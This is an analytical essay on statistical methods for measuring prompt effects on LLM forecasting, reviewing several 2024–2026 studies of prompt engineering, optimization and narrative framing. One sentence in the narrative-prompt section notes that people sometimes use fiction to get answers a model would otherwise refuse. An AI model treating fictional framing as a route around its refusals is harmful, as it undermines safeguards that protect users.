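A difference between two prompts at temperature 0 is in a sense an effect of the prompt, but it can be misleading. Suppose a model answers without writing out its reasoning and, under the default prompt, gives the answer "30" a probability of 51% and "40" a probability of 49%. A paraphrase reverses the two probabilities. At temperature 0, the forecast jumps from 30% to 40% every time. With ordinary sampling, the average forecast moves only from 34.9% to 35.1%. The two answers were almost equally likely under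 both prompts, but temperature 0 turned a 2-point change in their probabilities into a 10-point change in the forecast, with no visible noise.

Messing (2026) argues in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that temperature 0 hides a model's uncertainty without removing it. When a model reasons at length, always taking the most likely token can also commit it to an early choice that leads to an answer it wouldn't usually reach.

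Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* that parallel processing and how a server groups requests can change the output. Messing cites experiments at temperature 0 in which such causes made accuracy vary, with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

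Measuring noise at one temperature and the effect of wording at another is also a mistake. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures noise with ten sampled runs of one prompt, but measures the effect of wording with 30 prompt variants at temperature 0. The spread across those variants may include jumps like the one from 30% to 40%, which averaging over sampled runs would have smoothed out. It would be fairer to sample every prompt at the temperature of the main study.

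The same study, though, sensibly treats a model's standard deviation on a question as undefined if the model gives fewer than two valid answers. Otherwise a model that always refused would look perfectly stable.

### Comparing prompts question by question

More runs reduce the noise in a model's answers, which Wang (2025) calls prediction noise in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. They don't reduce data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Data noise can be large in forecasting because some questions are much harder than others. When Murphy compared 12 versions of forecasting agents on 400 questions, differences between questions accounted for 62.2% of the variation in scores, and differences between versions accounted for 2.7%.

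Putting the same questions to both prompts removes most of this problem. If *A* and *B* are the scores on one question under two prompts, the variance of their difference is

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2Cov(*A*, *B*).

The covariance is large when the same questions are hard under both prompts. As an invented example, suppose the Brier scores for single questions have a standard deviation of 0.20 under each prompt and a correlation of 0.91 between prompts. With 100 different questions for each prompt, the standard error of the difference in mean scores is √(0.08/100) = 0.028. With the same 100 questions for both, the variance of the difference for a single question falls from 0.08 to 0.08 − 2 × 0.91 × 0.04 = 0.0072, and the standard error falls to 0.0085. The smallest difference significant at the 5% level drops from 0.055 to 0.017. Without pairing, the same precision would take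 about 11 times as many questions for each prompt.

Wang reports that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 percentage points to be significantly different in an unpaired test, and by 8 in a paired one. Pairing the problems and also averaging many answers to each lowers the threshold to 2 to 4 points. Wang expects even larger gains in controlled experiments on similar models, which should include comparisons of two prompts on one model. However, all the data come from tasks with right and wrong answers, and the relative size of the two kinds of noise may differ for probability forecasts.

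Forecasts from two prompts can be paired by question but not by run, because the third run of one prompt has no special connection to the third run of the other. The analyst should therefore average each prompt's runs on a question before taking the difference between prompts.

### Counting the independent cases

A researcher who puts 100 questions to four models under both prompts gets 400 paired differences, but these aren't independent, because the four models share the questions and their outcomes. When an unlikely event happens, a prompt that raises the models' forecasts improves all four scores on that question. The four differences for a question therefore tend to go up or down together.

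With *n* questions, *m* models and a correlation of *ρ* between two models' differences on the same question, the effective number of cases is

*nm*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

The 400 rows carry as much information as 400/2.5 = 160 independent rows if *ρ* is 0.5, and as much as 100 if *ρ* is 1. Treating all 400 as independent when *ρ* is 0.5 makes the standard error too small by a factor of about 1.6, so a difference reported as 2.5 standard errors from zero is actually about 1.6 standard errors from zero.

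The easiest remedy is to average the four models' differences on each question and analyze the resulting 100 numbers. Another is a bootstrap, in which the researcher draws 100 questions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, keeps all the rows for each question drawn, and recalculates the result. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval.

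Rows about the same question can be correlated, whether they come from different variants of the question or from different models. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) handles variants with generalized estimating equations, a form of regression that allows for this correlation.

Sometimes even the questions aren't independent. Murphy's 400 include only 355 distinct ones, because some appear on two dates. Another 40 ask whether it will be warmer on a future date at French weather stations, whose temperatures had an average correlation of 0.93 with one another. One warm week could give many of those questions the same answer. A careful bootstrap would draw whole groups of related questions, which makes the intervals wider but reflects the uncertainty more accurately.

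Adding questions also doesn't make the result apply to other models. A precise estimate of the average effect on four models can still be wrong for a fifth.

### Why the Brier score hardly moves

Once the questions are paired, an analyst can measure the change in the forecasts and in their accuracy. The earlier formula for the expected Brier score requires an event's true probability, which nobody knows, so a version that uses outcomes is more useful.

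If the forecast *f* moves by *d* and the outcome is *o*, the squared error changes by

(*f* + *d* − *o*)² − (*f* − *o*)² = 2*d*(*f* − *o*) + *d*².

In the Anthropic example, *f* was 0.40, *d* was 0.15 and *o* was 1. The score changes by 2 × 0.15 × (−0.60) + 0.15² = −0.1575, from 0.36 to about 0.20.

The term 2*d*(*f* − *o*) is negative when the forecast moves toward the outcome and positive when it moves away. The *d*² term always makes the score worse. Suppose a new prompt moves forecasts up and down by 10 points in ways unrelated to their errors. Over many questions, the gains and losses in 2*d*(*f* − *o*) cancel, and only the average of *d*² remains. The mean Brier score therefore gets worse by 0.01, or by 0.0025 if the shifts are 5 points.

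The terms cancel only if the shifts are uncorrelated with the errors and either the shifts average zero or the original forecasts are right on average. A prompt that raises every forecast will worsen the score by more than *d*² if the forecasts were already too high on average, and may improve it if they were too low.

An increase of 0.01 in the Brier score is hard to detect. If the mean Brier score is 0.15, the typical error is √0.15, or 0.39, so for a 10-point shift the term 2*d*(*f* − *o*) is typically about ±0.077 on a single question. Its average over 100 questions has a standard error of 0.0077 from chance in the outcomes alone. A study would need about 470 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.01. The 10-point shifts themselves are about twice the noise floor for means of five runs, so a study could detect them with far fewer questions and without knowing the outcomes.

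The same algebra applies to run-to-run noise, which is also a shift unrelated to the error. It adds about *s*² to the expected Brier score of a single run, or 0.0088 when *s* is 0.094. Averaging five runs reduces this increase to 0.0018. Murphy proves that the squared error of an average forecast is never greater than the average squared error of the individual forecasts.

Averaging five runs would therefore improve that agent's score by about 0.007 without any change to the prompt, which is half the gain that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got from the scratchpad prompt in 2024. Comparing a new prompt's five-run average with a single run of the old one unfairly favors the new prompt. Similarly, a prompt that only makes a model's answers vary less between runs will improve its single-run score, even if its average forecast for each question stays the same.

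*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction for right-or-wrong tasks. It measures how much the average score varies between prompt templates and, separately, how much the result on each example varies. One of its measures leaves out examples that the model gets wrong with every template, because their lack of variation can make a poor model look robust. Similarly, a model that forecasts 50% for every question is stable but useless.

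### Showing that two prompts give the same result

When a study finds no significant difference between two prompts, its data are compatible with no difference, but they may be just as compatible with a large one, especially if the study is small. Studies often conclude from such a result that the prompt doesn't matter, but the result isn't enough to show that.

An equivalence test requires evidence that two prompts perform similarly. The researcher first decides how large a difference would matter, say 0.010 in mean Brier score. The test must then rule out differences above 0.010 and below −0.010, each at the 5% level. It does so if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between those limits.

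In these invented examples, the new prompt's mean Brier score is always 0.004 worse, and only the number of questions changes:

| Questions | Standard error | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within 0.010? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0120 | −0.016 to 0.024 | No (p = 0.74) | Not shown |
| 800 | 0.0030 | −0.001 to 0.009 | No (p = 0.18) | Yes |
| 5,000 | 0.0012 | 0.002 to 0.006 | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes |

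The study with 50 questions has the highest p-value but provides the weakest evidence that the prompts are the same, because its data are also consistent with a difference of 0.02. With 5,000 questions, the difference is almost certainly real but too small to matter by the standard the researcher set.

The limit should depend on the claim the study is meant to support. A limit of 0.010 is strict enough to support the 2024 finding that superforecasters beat every model, but too wide for ranking two models that are 0.003 apart. The limit also has to be set before the results come in, since almost any two prompts will count as equivalent if it is wide enough.

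With the per-question variation in this example, a study would need about 620 questions for an 80% chance of showing that the two prompts are equivalent, even if they were exactly equally accurate.

Passing the test on the Brier score doesn't show that the forecasts are the same either. The test should use the average signed shift for a claim about an average forecast, such as the mean probability over a set of risks, and the typical size of the shifts after subtracting noise for a claim about individual forecasts. The typical shift of 5.4 points calculated earlier would exceed a 5-point limit even if the increases and decreases canceled exactly.

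The opposite mistake is to test many prompts and report only the ones that reach significance. In a test of 38 prompts, the number used in some forecasting research, about two would pass at the 5% level by chance even if none had any effect.

### Dividing up the variance

Studies with several models and prompts often report what share of the variation is due to each. They treat a score as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the question, an effect of the model, an effect of the prompt, the interactions among these, and noise. The prompt's share is

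variance due to the prompt/total variance.

The prompt's share of the variance includes only its average effect across models and questions. If a prompt raises one model's forecasts and lowers another's by the same amount, that variation counts as interaction between model and prompt, and the prompt's own share can be zero. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, where several models judge other models' replies, the wording of the judges' prompt accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the average rating, while the interaction between prompt and judge accounted for 12.4%.

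In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) found a case where the prompt explained very little of the variance in results. They repeatedly asked models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later, then calculated the annual interest rate that best fit each model's choices. To test robustness, they added a line with the user's name, using 36 names on six models. The choice of model explained 97.9% of the variance in the interest rates, and the name explained 0.31% (p = 0.73).

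That is about what names with no effect would produce. Model and name together leave 1.8% of the variance unexplained, and with that much residual variation, 36 meaningless labels would pick up a share of about 0.36% by chance. The design was also good at suppressing noise, because each interest rate summarized hundreds of choices. (The paper gives the delay before the larger payment as one month in one place and one year in another.)

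Fish and colleagues conclude that changes to the prompt have little effect on the score, but their evidence supports this only for changes of name. The 36 variants differed only in that one word, so they don't test the effect of deleting the background or rewriting the advice on reasoning. The scores also measure a tendency to prefer money now or later, so they aren't forecasts that an outcome could prove right or wrong.

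The overall test found no effect of the name, but one model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, responded differently to male and female names.

The 97.9% depends partly on which models took part. In the main version of the test, which had no names, Gemini 3 Pro Preview's interest rate was 11.3%, while the other five models in the name test had rates between 3.8% and 6.8%. If the name test had the same pattern, leaving out Gemini would cut the variance between models by more than 80%. The share due to names would then rise about fivefold, even though the names' effect would be the same.

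The share also depends on what researchers measure. Haase and colleagues asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each:

| Source of variation | Originality of the ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Interaction of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Run-to-run noise | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The prompts had a large effect on originality but little effect on the number of ideas, even though both measures came from the same replies. This difference is not surprising, because Haase and colleagues chose several of the prompts to encourage creativity. But since the effect depends on the measure, it is unwise to quote a single figure for how sensitive models are to prompts.

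Haase and colleagues could separate noise from the prompt's effect because they ran every prompt many times. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, padding and paraphrases to standard benchmarks, and report that such changes account for up to half of the variance in a model's performance. But they ran each version only once, so, as they acknowledge, this figure is an upper bound. A model with a 70% chance of answering a question correctly under any wording would still be right on some versions and wrong on others. This noise alone would add 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 to the variance attributed to the prompt.

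Run-to-run noise can also be substantial even when it accounts for a small share of the variance. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) collected three forecasts from a model for each of 6,075 survey responses and found that about 96% of the variance lay between responses rather than between repeated calls. If probabilities with a total standard deviation of 30 points had the same split, the remaining 4% would correspond to noise with a standard deviation of 6 points, since √0.04 × 30 = 6. Two single runs on the same question would then differ by nearly 7 points on average. Variance shares should therefore always be reported with the standard deviations in points.

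The variances themselves are useful for planning a study. In a simplified version of Messing's formula for a single model, the variance of the mean score from *N* questions, *V* prompts and *R* runs is

*σ*²(question)/*N* + *σ*²(prompt)/*V* + *σ*²(question × prompt)/(*NV*) + *σ*²(noise)/(*NVR*).

Only adding prompts reduces the second term. Suppose the standard deviations of the Brier score are 0.20 for questions, 0.01 for prompts, 0.05 for the interaction and 0.10 for noise. With 10,000 calls, running one prompt on 10,000 questions gives a standard error of 0.0103, nearly all of it from the choice of prompt. Running ten prompts on the same 1,000 questions reduces it to 0.0072. In two of Messing's applications, conventional standard errors, which ignore such choices, were 53% to 70% too small.

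This calculation treats the prompts as a sample from all the reasonable prompts the researchers might have written, so it applies to a claim about how well a model forecasts in general. For a claim about how well it forecasts with one default prompt, the variance between prompts doesn't matter, and it makes sense to use the whole budget on questions.

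## What happens when the instructions change

Advice is easy to add to a forecasting prompt, and the literature on human forecasting offers plenty of it. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 37 such additions against a prompt with no advice. They conclude that prompting has little or no effect on accuracy. Their data support a weaker claim, and two oddities in their tables change how to read the main result.

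### One bare prompt and 37 changes to it

The control prompt consists of a request for a probability between 0% and 100%, instructions for formatting the answer, and the question. It assigns no role and includes no background, news or hints. Each other prompt adds an instruction or rewrites the request to include one. Some of the instructions come from research on human forecasters, such as starting from a base rate. Others come from folklore about prompting language models, such as promising a tip or saying the answer matters for the user's career.

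Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B each answered 100 yes-or-no questions once under every prompt, at temperature 0 and without being able to search for news. Newer models have since replaced all four. The questions came from ForecastBench and resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. One was whether Ukraine would regain Crimea by the end of the year, and another was whether a French weather station would be warmer on December 15 than on December 8.

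For each question and model, the researchers subtracted the control prompt's Brier score from the score of the prompt being tested. Their preregistered main analysis was a mixed-effects regression, which gives each question and each model its own baseline. They also ran simple t-tests, which treat every difference as independent. The table shows nine of the 37 prompts. Negative numbers mean better forecasts than the control's.

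| Prompt | What it asks for | Main analysis | Simple average | Mean distance from 50%, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Only the forecast | n/a | n/a | 13.4 |
| Frequency-Based Reasoning | In how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 | −0.019 | 15.2 |
| Base Rate First | A historical frequency, then adjustments | −0.011 | −0.016 | 15.9 |
| Chain of Thought | Step-by-step reasoning | −0.011 | −0.016 | 17.2 |
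| Step-Back | A general principle to guide the answer | −0.011 | −0.015 | 15.1 |
| Superforecasting Persona | The role of an accurate superforecaster | −0.001 | −0.006 | 17.1 |
| Emotional Prompt | Nothing new, but says the answer matters for a career | +0.004 | 0.000 | 13.4 |
| Tipping | Nothing new, but offers money | +0.006 | +0.002 | 16.0 |
| Bayesian Reasoning | A prior, then an update for each piece of information | +0.030 | +0.025 | 19.9 |
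| Propose-Evaluate-Select | Five candidate answers, then the most promising one | +0.033 | +0.028 | 17.5 |

In the main analysis, only the Bayesian Reasoning and Propose-Evaluate-Select prompts had significant effects after a correction for multiple tests, and both made the forecasts worse. In the t-tests, these two harmful effects were still significant, and so were the improvements from Frequency-Based Reasoning, Base Rate First and Step-Back.

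One prompt doesn't belong in the comparison because it let the models decline to forecast. They declined often enough that only 238 paired differences remained, compared with 391 for many of the other prompts. The prompt's estimated effect of zero therefore applies only to the questions the models answered.

### Two oddities in the main analysis

The regression table lists p-values both unadjusted and adjusted for multiple tests. For Frequency-Based Reasoning, the unadjusted p-value is listed as 0.128, but the estimate is 2.563 standard errors below zero, which implies a p-value of about 0.010.

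The Benjamini–Hochberg correction explains the gap. It limits the share of false positives among significant results by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests divided by the p-value's rank. Frequency-Based Reasoning has the third-smallest of the 37 p-values, and 0.0104 × 37/3 = 0.128. The same calculation reproduces the next four values in the column. So the column labelled as unadjusted seems to be adjusted already, and the "adjusted" column, which gives 0.774 for most prompts, seems to have been corrected twice.

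The same results remain significant after a single correction. But Schoenegger and colleagues also write that only the two harmful prompts differ from the control before adjustment, which is wrong if the column is mislabelled. In that case, five more prompts have raw p-values below 0.05. They are the four helpful prompts at the top of the table and one warning against round numbers, which did slightly worse. The properly adjusted p-value is about 0.13 for Frequency-Based Reasoning and 0.25 for Base Rate First. These are weak hints of a benefit, but 0.774 makes them look like noise.

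The estimates are also odd. The paper describes them as differences from the control, yet the 37 estimates average almost exactly zero, as do the 18 in a follow-up study. Every estimate in the first study, except the one for the prompt that allowed refusals, is 0.004 to 0.006 higher than the simple average for the same prompt. The simple averages have a mean of about −0.005.

Comparing each prompt with the average of all the prompts, instead of with the control, would produce this pattern. If that is what happened, the main analysis shows that base-rate prompts did about 0.01 better than a typical added instruction. In the simple averages, which do allow a comparison with the control, 25 of the 37 prompts did better than the control.

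### Effects that the test could have missed

The standard errors in the main analysis are about 0.0055, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.011 on either side of an estimate. For Base Rate First, the interval runs from −0.022 to almost zero. Only a handful of the 37 prompts would meet the previous section's equivalence standard with a limit of 0.010, because an estimate would have to be within about 0.001 of zero to pass.

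An effect of 0.01 would not be trivial. The models' average Brier scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227, so an improvement of 0.01 would add about a quarter to a typical model's advantage over always answering 50%.

The small advantage also limits what any instruction could achieve. A model without news has little information about next week's temperature or exchange rate, and telling it to reason carefully doesn't add any. Instructions might have a larger or smaller effect when the prompt contains evidence to reason about, but the experiment can't show which.

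Selection makes the best results look better than they are. Even if all 37 prompts were equally good and their errors independent, we would expect the top score to be about 2.1 standard errors, or 0.012, better than average. The best prompt actually scored 0.014 better. The two harmful prompts scored 0.030 and 0.033 worse, far more than bad luck among 37 prompts would explain if the standard errors are right.

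Those standard errors are probably too small. The regression assumes that results vary equally for all prompts, but the differences for Bayesian Reasoning had a standard deviation of 0.172, against about 0.11 for most of the others. In the t-test, which uses the prompt's own variation, the harm is 2.9 standard errors instead of 5.4. The four models also answered the same questions, so their differences may be correlated. If the correlation on a question is 0.5, as in the earlier example, the 2.9 standard errors fall to 1.8, and the 3.7 for Propose-Evaluate-Select fall to 2.3. A p-value below 0.001 therefore overstates the evidence, though the harm is still more likely than not to be real, especially since Schoenegger and colleagues report it for all four models.

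All 37 comparisons also rely on the same control answers, because each model answered the control prompt only once per question. If the control happened to do badly on a few questions, every other prompt would look better by comparison. The 25 prompts that beat the control are therefore not 25 independent pieces of evidence that instructions help. Running several paraphrases of the control would have shown how much the results depended on the wording of one sentence. Each paraphrase would have taken 400 calls, compared with 14,800 for the other prompts.

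Some of the prompts contain no advice about forecasting, so they can serve as rough placebos. Having the model repeat the question before answering improved the simple average by 0.011, and printing the question twice improved it by 0.009. Base Rate First improved it by 0.016. Perhaps almost any added text would have produced half or more of its apparent benefit over the control, either because extra text gives a model room to reason or because the control run was unlucky.

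### Bolder forecasts, for better and worse

The prompts changed the forecasts more than the accuracy scores suggest. Forecasts were an average of 11.9 points from 50% when the prompt warned against anchoring on initial values, and 19.9 points with the Bayesian Reasoning prompt. The superforecaster role raised the average distance from 13.4 to 17.1 points but hardly changed the Brier score. Someone who uses the probabilities themselves would get noticeably more confident forecasts with that role, with no assurance that the confidence was justified.

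Applying the previous section's formula for a shift to the published averages also shows why some bolder prompts did well and others badly. Compared with a forecast of 50%, a forecast *d* away from 50% changes the Brier score by *d*² − *d* if it leans toward the actual outcome and by *d*² + *d* if it leans away. The mean and standard deviation of the forecasts under each prompt give the average of *d*², and the rest of the change in the score must come from the direction in which the forecasts leaned. The figures are approximate because some answers are missing.

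| Prompt | Change due to boldness | Change due to direction | Total change from the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-Based Reasoning | +0.010 | −0.029 | −0.019 |
| Base Rate First | +0.012 | −0.028 | −0.016 |
| Chain of Thought | +0.017 | −0.033 | −0.016 |
| Bayesian Reasoning | +0.027 | −0.002 | +0.025 |
| Propose-Evaluate-Select | +0.015 | +0.013 | +0.028 |

The first three prompts made the models' forecasts bolder and moved enough of them in the right direction to justify it. Bayesian Reasoning made the forecasts much bolder with almost no benefit. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing the underlying reasoning. The absence of news may have made this worse. The prompt called for an update on each new piece of information, but a model without search can only restate information already included in its prior, and updating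 on it again counts the same evidence twice.

Propose-Evaluate-Select was worse still, because its forecasts also leaned the wrong way more often or more strongly. The prompt has the model propose five answers and keep one. Averaging the five would have cancelled some of their errors, whereas picking the most promising may favor the one with the most persuasive argument. Schoenegger and colleagues instead suggest that having to propose and evaluate competing predictions in one reply confuses models, and the data don't distinguish between the two explanations.

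Later work gives some support to the finding about Bayesian instructions. In a separate experiment by Wilson, prompts with "Bayesian" in their names tended to do worse than the control. Metaculus found the same in a second round, though in a small sample. In 2026, Murphy tested a more serious version of the idea with an agent that searches for evidence. The agent was less accurate when it made explicit Bayesian updates, using likelihoods estimated by the model, than when it revised its beliefs informally.

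The base-rate prompts may have helped by lowering forecasts overall, without improving the model's reasoning. Their forecasts averaged about 43%, the lowest of any prompts, compared with 45.3% for the control. If 35% of the questions resolved Yes, lowering every forecast by 2.5 points would improve the Brier score by 0.0045, even if the model got no better at distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. If this explains the benefit, the same prompts could make forecasts worse on questions where most events happen.

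Personas have had little effect on accuracy in other studies too. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) removed persona descriptions from prompts for macroeconomic forecasts and found no significant loss of accuracy. Those prompts also contained European Central Bank communications, current data and the medians of past expert surveys, so a persona had little to add. In *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025), personas affected how stable labor-market forecasts were, but not necessarily how accurate they were.

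### Combining the advice

Real forecasting prompts usually contain several instructions. In their follow-up, Schoenegger and colleagues tested 18 prompts. Some combined prompts that had done well in the t-tests, some were written by OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools, and others came from earlier research. The researchers also added o1 and o1-mini, early models that reason before answering, and moved the question to the end of every prompt so that its position would not vary.

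The best-performing prompt combined all the successful advice from research on people: begin with a base rate, list reasons on both sides, imagine the event having happened and not having happened, and count similar cases out of 100. It beat the control by 0.017 in the simple average and beat the typical prompt by 0.009. Neither difference was significant after correction.

Even this modest advantage is probably overstated. The researchers chose ingredients that had done well on these 100 questions, then tested the combinations on the same questions. If Base Rate First did well partly because many of these events didn't happen, the combined prompt benefited from the same accident. Other combinations were disappointing. Base Rate First and Chain of Thought each had a simple average of −0.016 in the first study, but their combination had only −0.007 in the second, although the second study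 also included different models.

Only one prompt had a significant effect, and it made forecasts worse, by 0.023 in the main analysis. Superforecasters had written it for ForecastBench. The model had to restate the question as a claim, give odds for it, think of two or three related claims, say how each would change the odds, and settle on final odds. Superforecasters might use this procedure well themselves, but its steps gave these models several extra chances to make mistakes. The last step is also confusing, because it asks for an odds ratio and then for a number between 0 and 100 with a percent sign. Odds of 3 to 1 are 75%, but a model could write 3 or 75. Forecasts under this prompt averaged 50%, compared with 38.4% for a prompt that combined the two base-rate instructions.

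The t-test for the odds prompt was no longer significant after correction (adjusted p = 0.124). Each t-test in the follow-up used about 465 of the 600 possible differences (six models on 100 questions).

Schoenegger and colleagues report that the reasoning models behaved much like the others. But nearly all their estimates average over models, which can hide opposite effects on different models. An experiment that treats each model separately found signs of such opposite effects.

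### Breeding a better prompt

Metaculus published that experiment on June 9, 2025. Wilson started from the template prompt described in the first section and used automated search to look for a better one. The template already contains a lot of advice, so it was a harder baseline to beat than Schoenegger's bare control.

An optimizer started with the template and used other models to research and brainstorm 25 more prompts. It tested every prompt on 112 training questions, kept the five best, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro revise or combine them into 25 new ones. Each revision request included Gemini's reasoning on the questions where the prompt had scored worst. The optimizer repeated this cycle until it had tried 100 prompts. All of them included the same kind of news summaries, and none included the usual background paragraph.

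Since the questions were still open, Wilson scored the forecasts against the forecast of the Metaculus community. If the community's probability is *c* and the model's is *p*, the score is

100 × [*c*(log₂ *p* + 1) + (1 − *c*)(log₂(1 − *p*) + 1)].

A forecast of 50% always scores 0, and matching the community exactly earns the best possible score on a question. The logarithmic score penalizes extreme mistakes heavily. If the community is at 50% and a model forecasts 5%, it loses 120 points on that question, which lowers its average over 230 questions by half a point.

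The prompts that scored best on the training questions were then compared with the template on 230 new questions. Using new questions removes the advantage of prompts that scored well in training by luck. Schoenegger's follow-up did not remove this advantage. The table gives average scores with 90% confidence intervals.

| Model | Template prompt | First optimized prompt | Second optimized prompt |
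|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.4 ± 8.0 | 0.4 ± 7.1 | 11.7 ± 4.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 ± 6.3 | 21.5 ± 4.0 | 19.7 ± 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3 ± 3.9 | 16.3 ± 6.6 | 18.1 ± 3.5 |

The perfect score on these questions was 38.8. The gain of 18 points for GPT-4.1-nano is large and statistically significant, but the model started below zero, worse than someone who answered 50% to everything. A prompt that only stopped extreme mistakes would have helped it a great deal. GPT-4.1 gained 6.5 points with the better prompt. If the two intervals in the table were independent, the 90% interval for this gain would be about 6.5 ± 7.5 points, which includes zero. All the prompts were tested on the same questions, so a paired comparison would probably be more precise, and Wilson planned more exact tests. The optimizer found no prompt better than the template for DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the three models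 that reasons before it answers.

Wilson also tried GPT-4.1's two best prompts on other models. They beat the template on two other OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini, but did worse than it on DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Many of these differences were too small to be conclusive. Still, they are a reason to doubt that an instruction tested on one model will work on another. They also complicate the idea that only weak models benefit, because o4-mini, which reasons before answering, improved with prompts developed for GPT-4.1.

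It was much easier to make the forecasts worse than better. Many of the 100 candidate prompts scored below the template, some by a wide margin, and they also scored badly on the test questions. Together with the harmful prompts in Schoenegger's experiments, this suggests that most reasonable prompts are about equally good and that the main danger is an elaborate prompt that interferes with the model's forecasting.

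The improvement for GPT-4.1 did not appear when its forecasts were scored against actual outcomes. In fall 2025, Metaculus entered the model in a live tournament with both prompts. Over about 350 questions, the optimized prompt averaged 2.76 points per question and the template averaged 4.71. That 2-point gap could easily be chance, because averages are still quite uncertain after several hundred questions. In spring 2026, for example, the optimized bot averaged 6.84, and Metaculus gave a 95% interval of 3.10 to 10.57.

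Metaculus lists several possible reasons, none of them tested. The community's forecasts may have been out of date, or the training questions may have been unlike those in the tournament. Another suggestion, which fits the earlier numbers especially well, is that the optimizer ran each prompt once per question, whereas the live bots combine five forecasts. Single runs favor a prompt that merely makes a model's answers less erratic. In the table, the intervals for both OpenAI models are narrower with the optimized prompts, so their scores varied less from question to question. At least part of the gain may therefore have been a benefit that combining five runs of the template already provided.

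Other attempts to automate the search for better prompts have produced little or no improvement. In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Self-Improve*, Kacholia had nine models, including some reasoning models, analyze their own forecasting record and rewrite their prompts. Their accuracy did not improve. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) evolved prompts automatically and found that this barely affected performance.

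### Asking for a story instead of a forecast

The instructions discussed so far don't change the task. A prompt can also change the task, and the effect can then be far larger. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) compared a direct prompt with one that asked for fiction. The direct prompt told the model that it was a superforecaster and had it consider what could push the probability up or down, then give a range and a final number. The narrative prompt asked for a script, set on the day the question resolves, in which the famous forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the outcome. Both prompts included the same news articles.

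The idea had some support. An earlier study had got GPT-4 to predict Grammy winners by asking for a story about a family watching the ceremony, and people sometimes use fiction to get answers a model would otherwise refuse to give. Lu drew the questions from a Metaculus tournament in the second half of 2024 and took five forecasts per question. The table shows the Brier scores of the median forecasts for seven of the twelve models.

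| Model | Direct prompt | Narrative prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 | +0.063 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 | +0.030 |
| o4-mini | 0.159 | 0.198 | +0.039 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 | +0.054 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 | 0.194 | +0.006 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 | −0.005 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.207 | 0.218 | +0.011 |

The loss for o3 is about twice as large as the worst effect in Schoenegger's experiments and erases more than half of the model's advantage over always answering 50%. Qwen3-235B is an exception and did slightly better with the story, though by much less than the standard error. With the direct prompt, o3 ranked first of the twelve models, but with the story it fell behind GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B, GPT-4o and o4-mini.

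The narrative prompt changed several things at once, so the fictional framing may not be what worsened the scores. The prompt set the scene on the resolution date, when the characters would already know the answer. It also said that the two experts are never wrong, because without that line the models sometimes wrote scripts in which the experts regretted a failed prediction. An expert who is never wrong has little reason to give a probability like 60%. The standard error of o3's score also doubled with the narrative prompt. If both scores cover the same number of questions, o3's results varied twice as much from question to question, which would happen if many forecasts had moved close to 0% or 100%. An ablation that removed the line about infallible experts would be easy to run, and would show whether the scores worsened because of the story or only because of the certainty that came with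 it.

### Instructions and the models of 2026

Most of the models were already out of date in early 2026, so these numbers are not reliable estimates for current systems. Newer models write out long chains of reasoning without being asked. Telling them to think step by step probably adds little, and imposing a particular order of steps might interfere more than it used to, but both claims are guesses. Designers of new benchmarks still give the traditional advice. For example, the prompt in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) includes an instruction to start with the outside view, meaning the base rate.

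Metaculus often argues that models matter more than prompts, but some of its evidence can't support the comparison. In its analysis of the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus based this conclusion on its own simple bots, which performed best with the newest models. Those bots all used the same prompt, so their results show that the choice of model matters a lot when the prompt is fixed, but they don't show how much a different prompt would have changed the forecasts. In the spring 2026 report, Metaculus adds that prompt engineering has less impact on stronger models. The optimizer results suggest the same, but they come from only a few models, all from 2025 or earlier.

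Surveys of people who build forecasting bots cover newer models. Among prizewinners in the fall 2025 tournament, bots that calculated base rates rigorously tended to score higher (correlation 0.38, p = 0.032). In the spring 2026 survey, Metaculus found a correlation of only 0.02 between base-rate calculation and score among 41 bots. The correlation with score was −0.07 for self-critique and −0.10 for scenario analysis, and none of the survey's 33 features was significant after correction.

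A correlation of 0.02 among 41 bots has a 95% interval from about −0.29 to 0.33, so a moderate benefit or harm is still possible. The bots also differed in their models, search tools and budgets, any of which could hide or mimic the effect of an instruction. Using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast had the highest correlation, at 0.42, and even that was not significant after correction. A survey like this is useful for deciding which instructions to test, but it can't replace an ablation.

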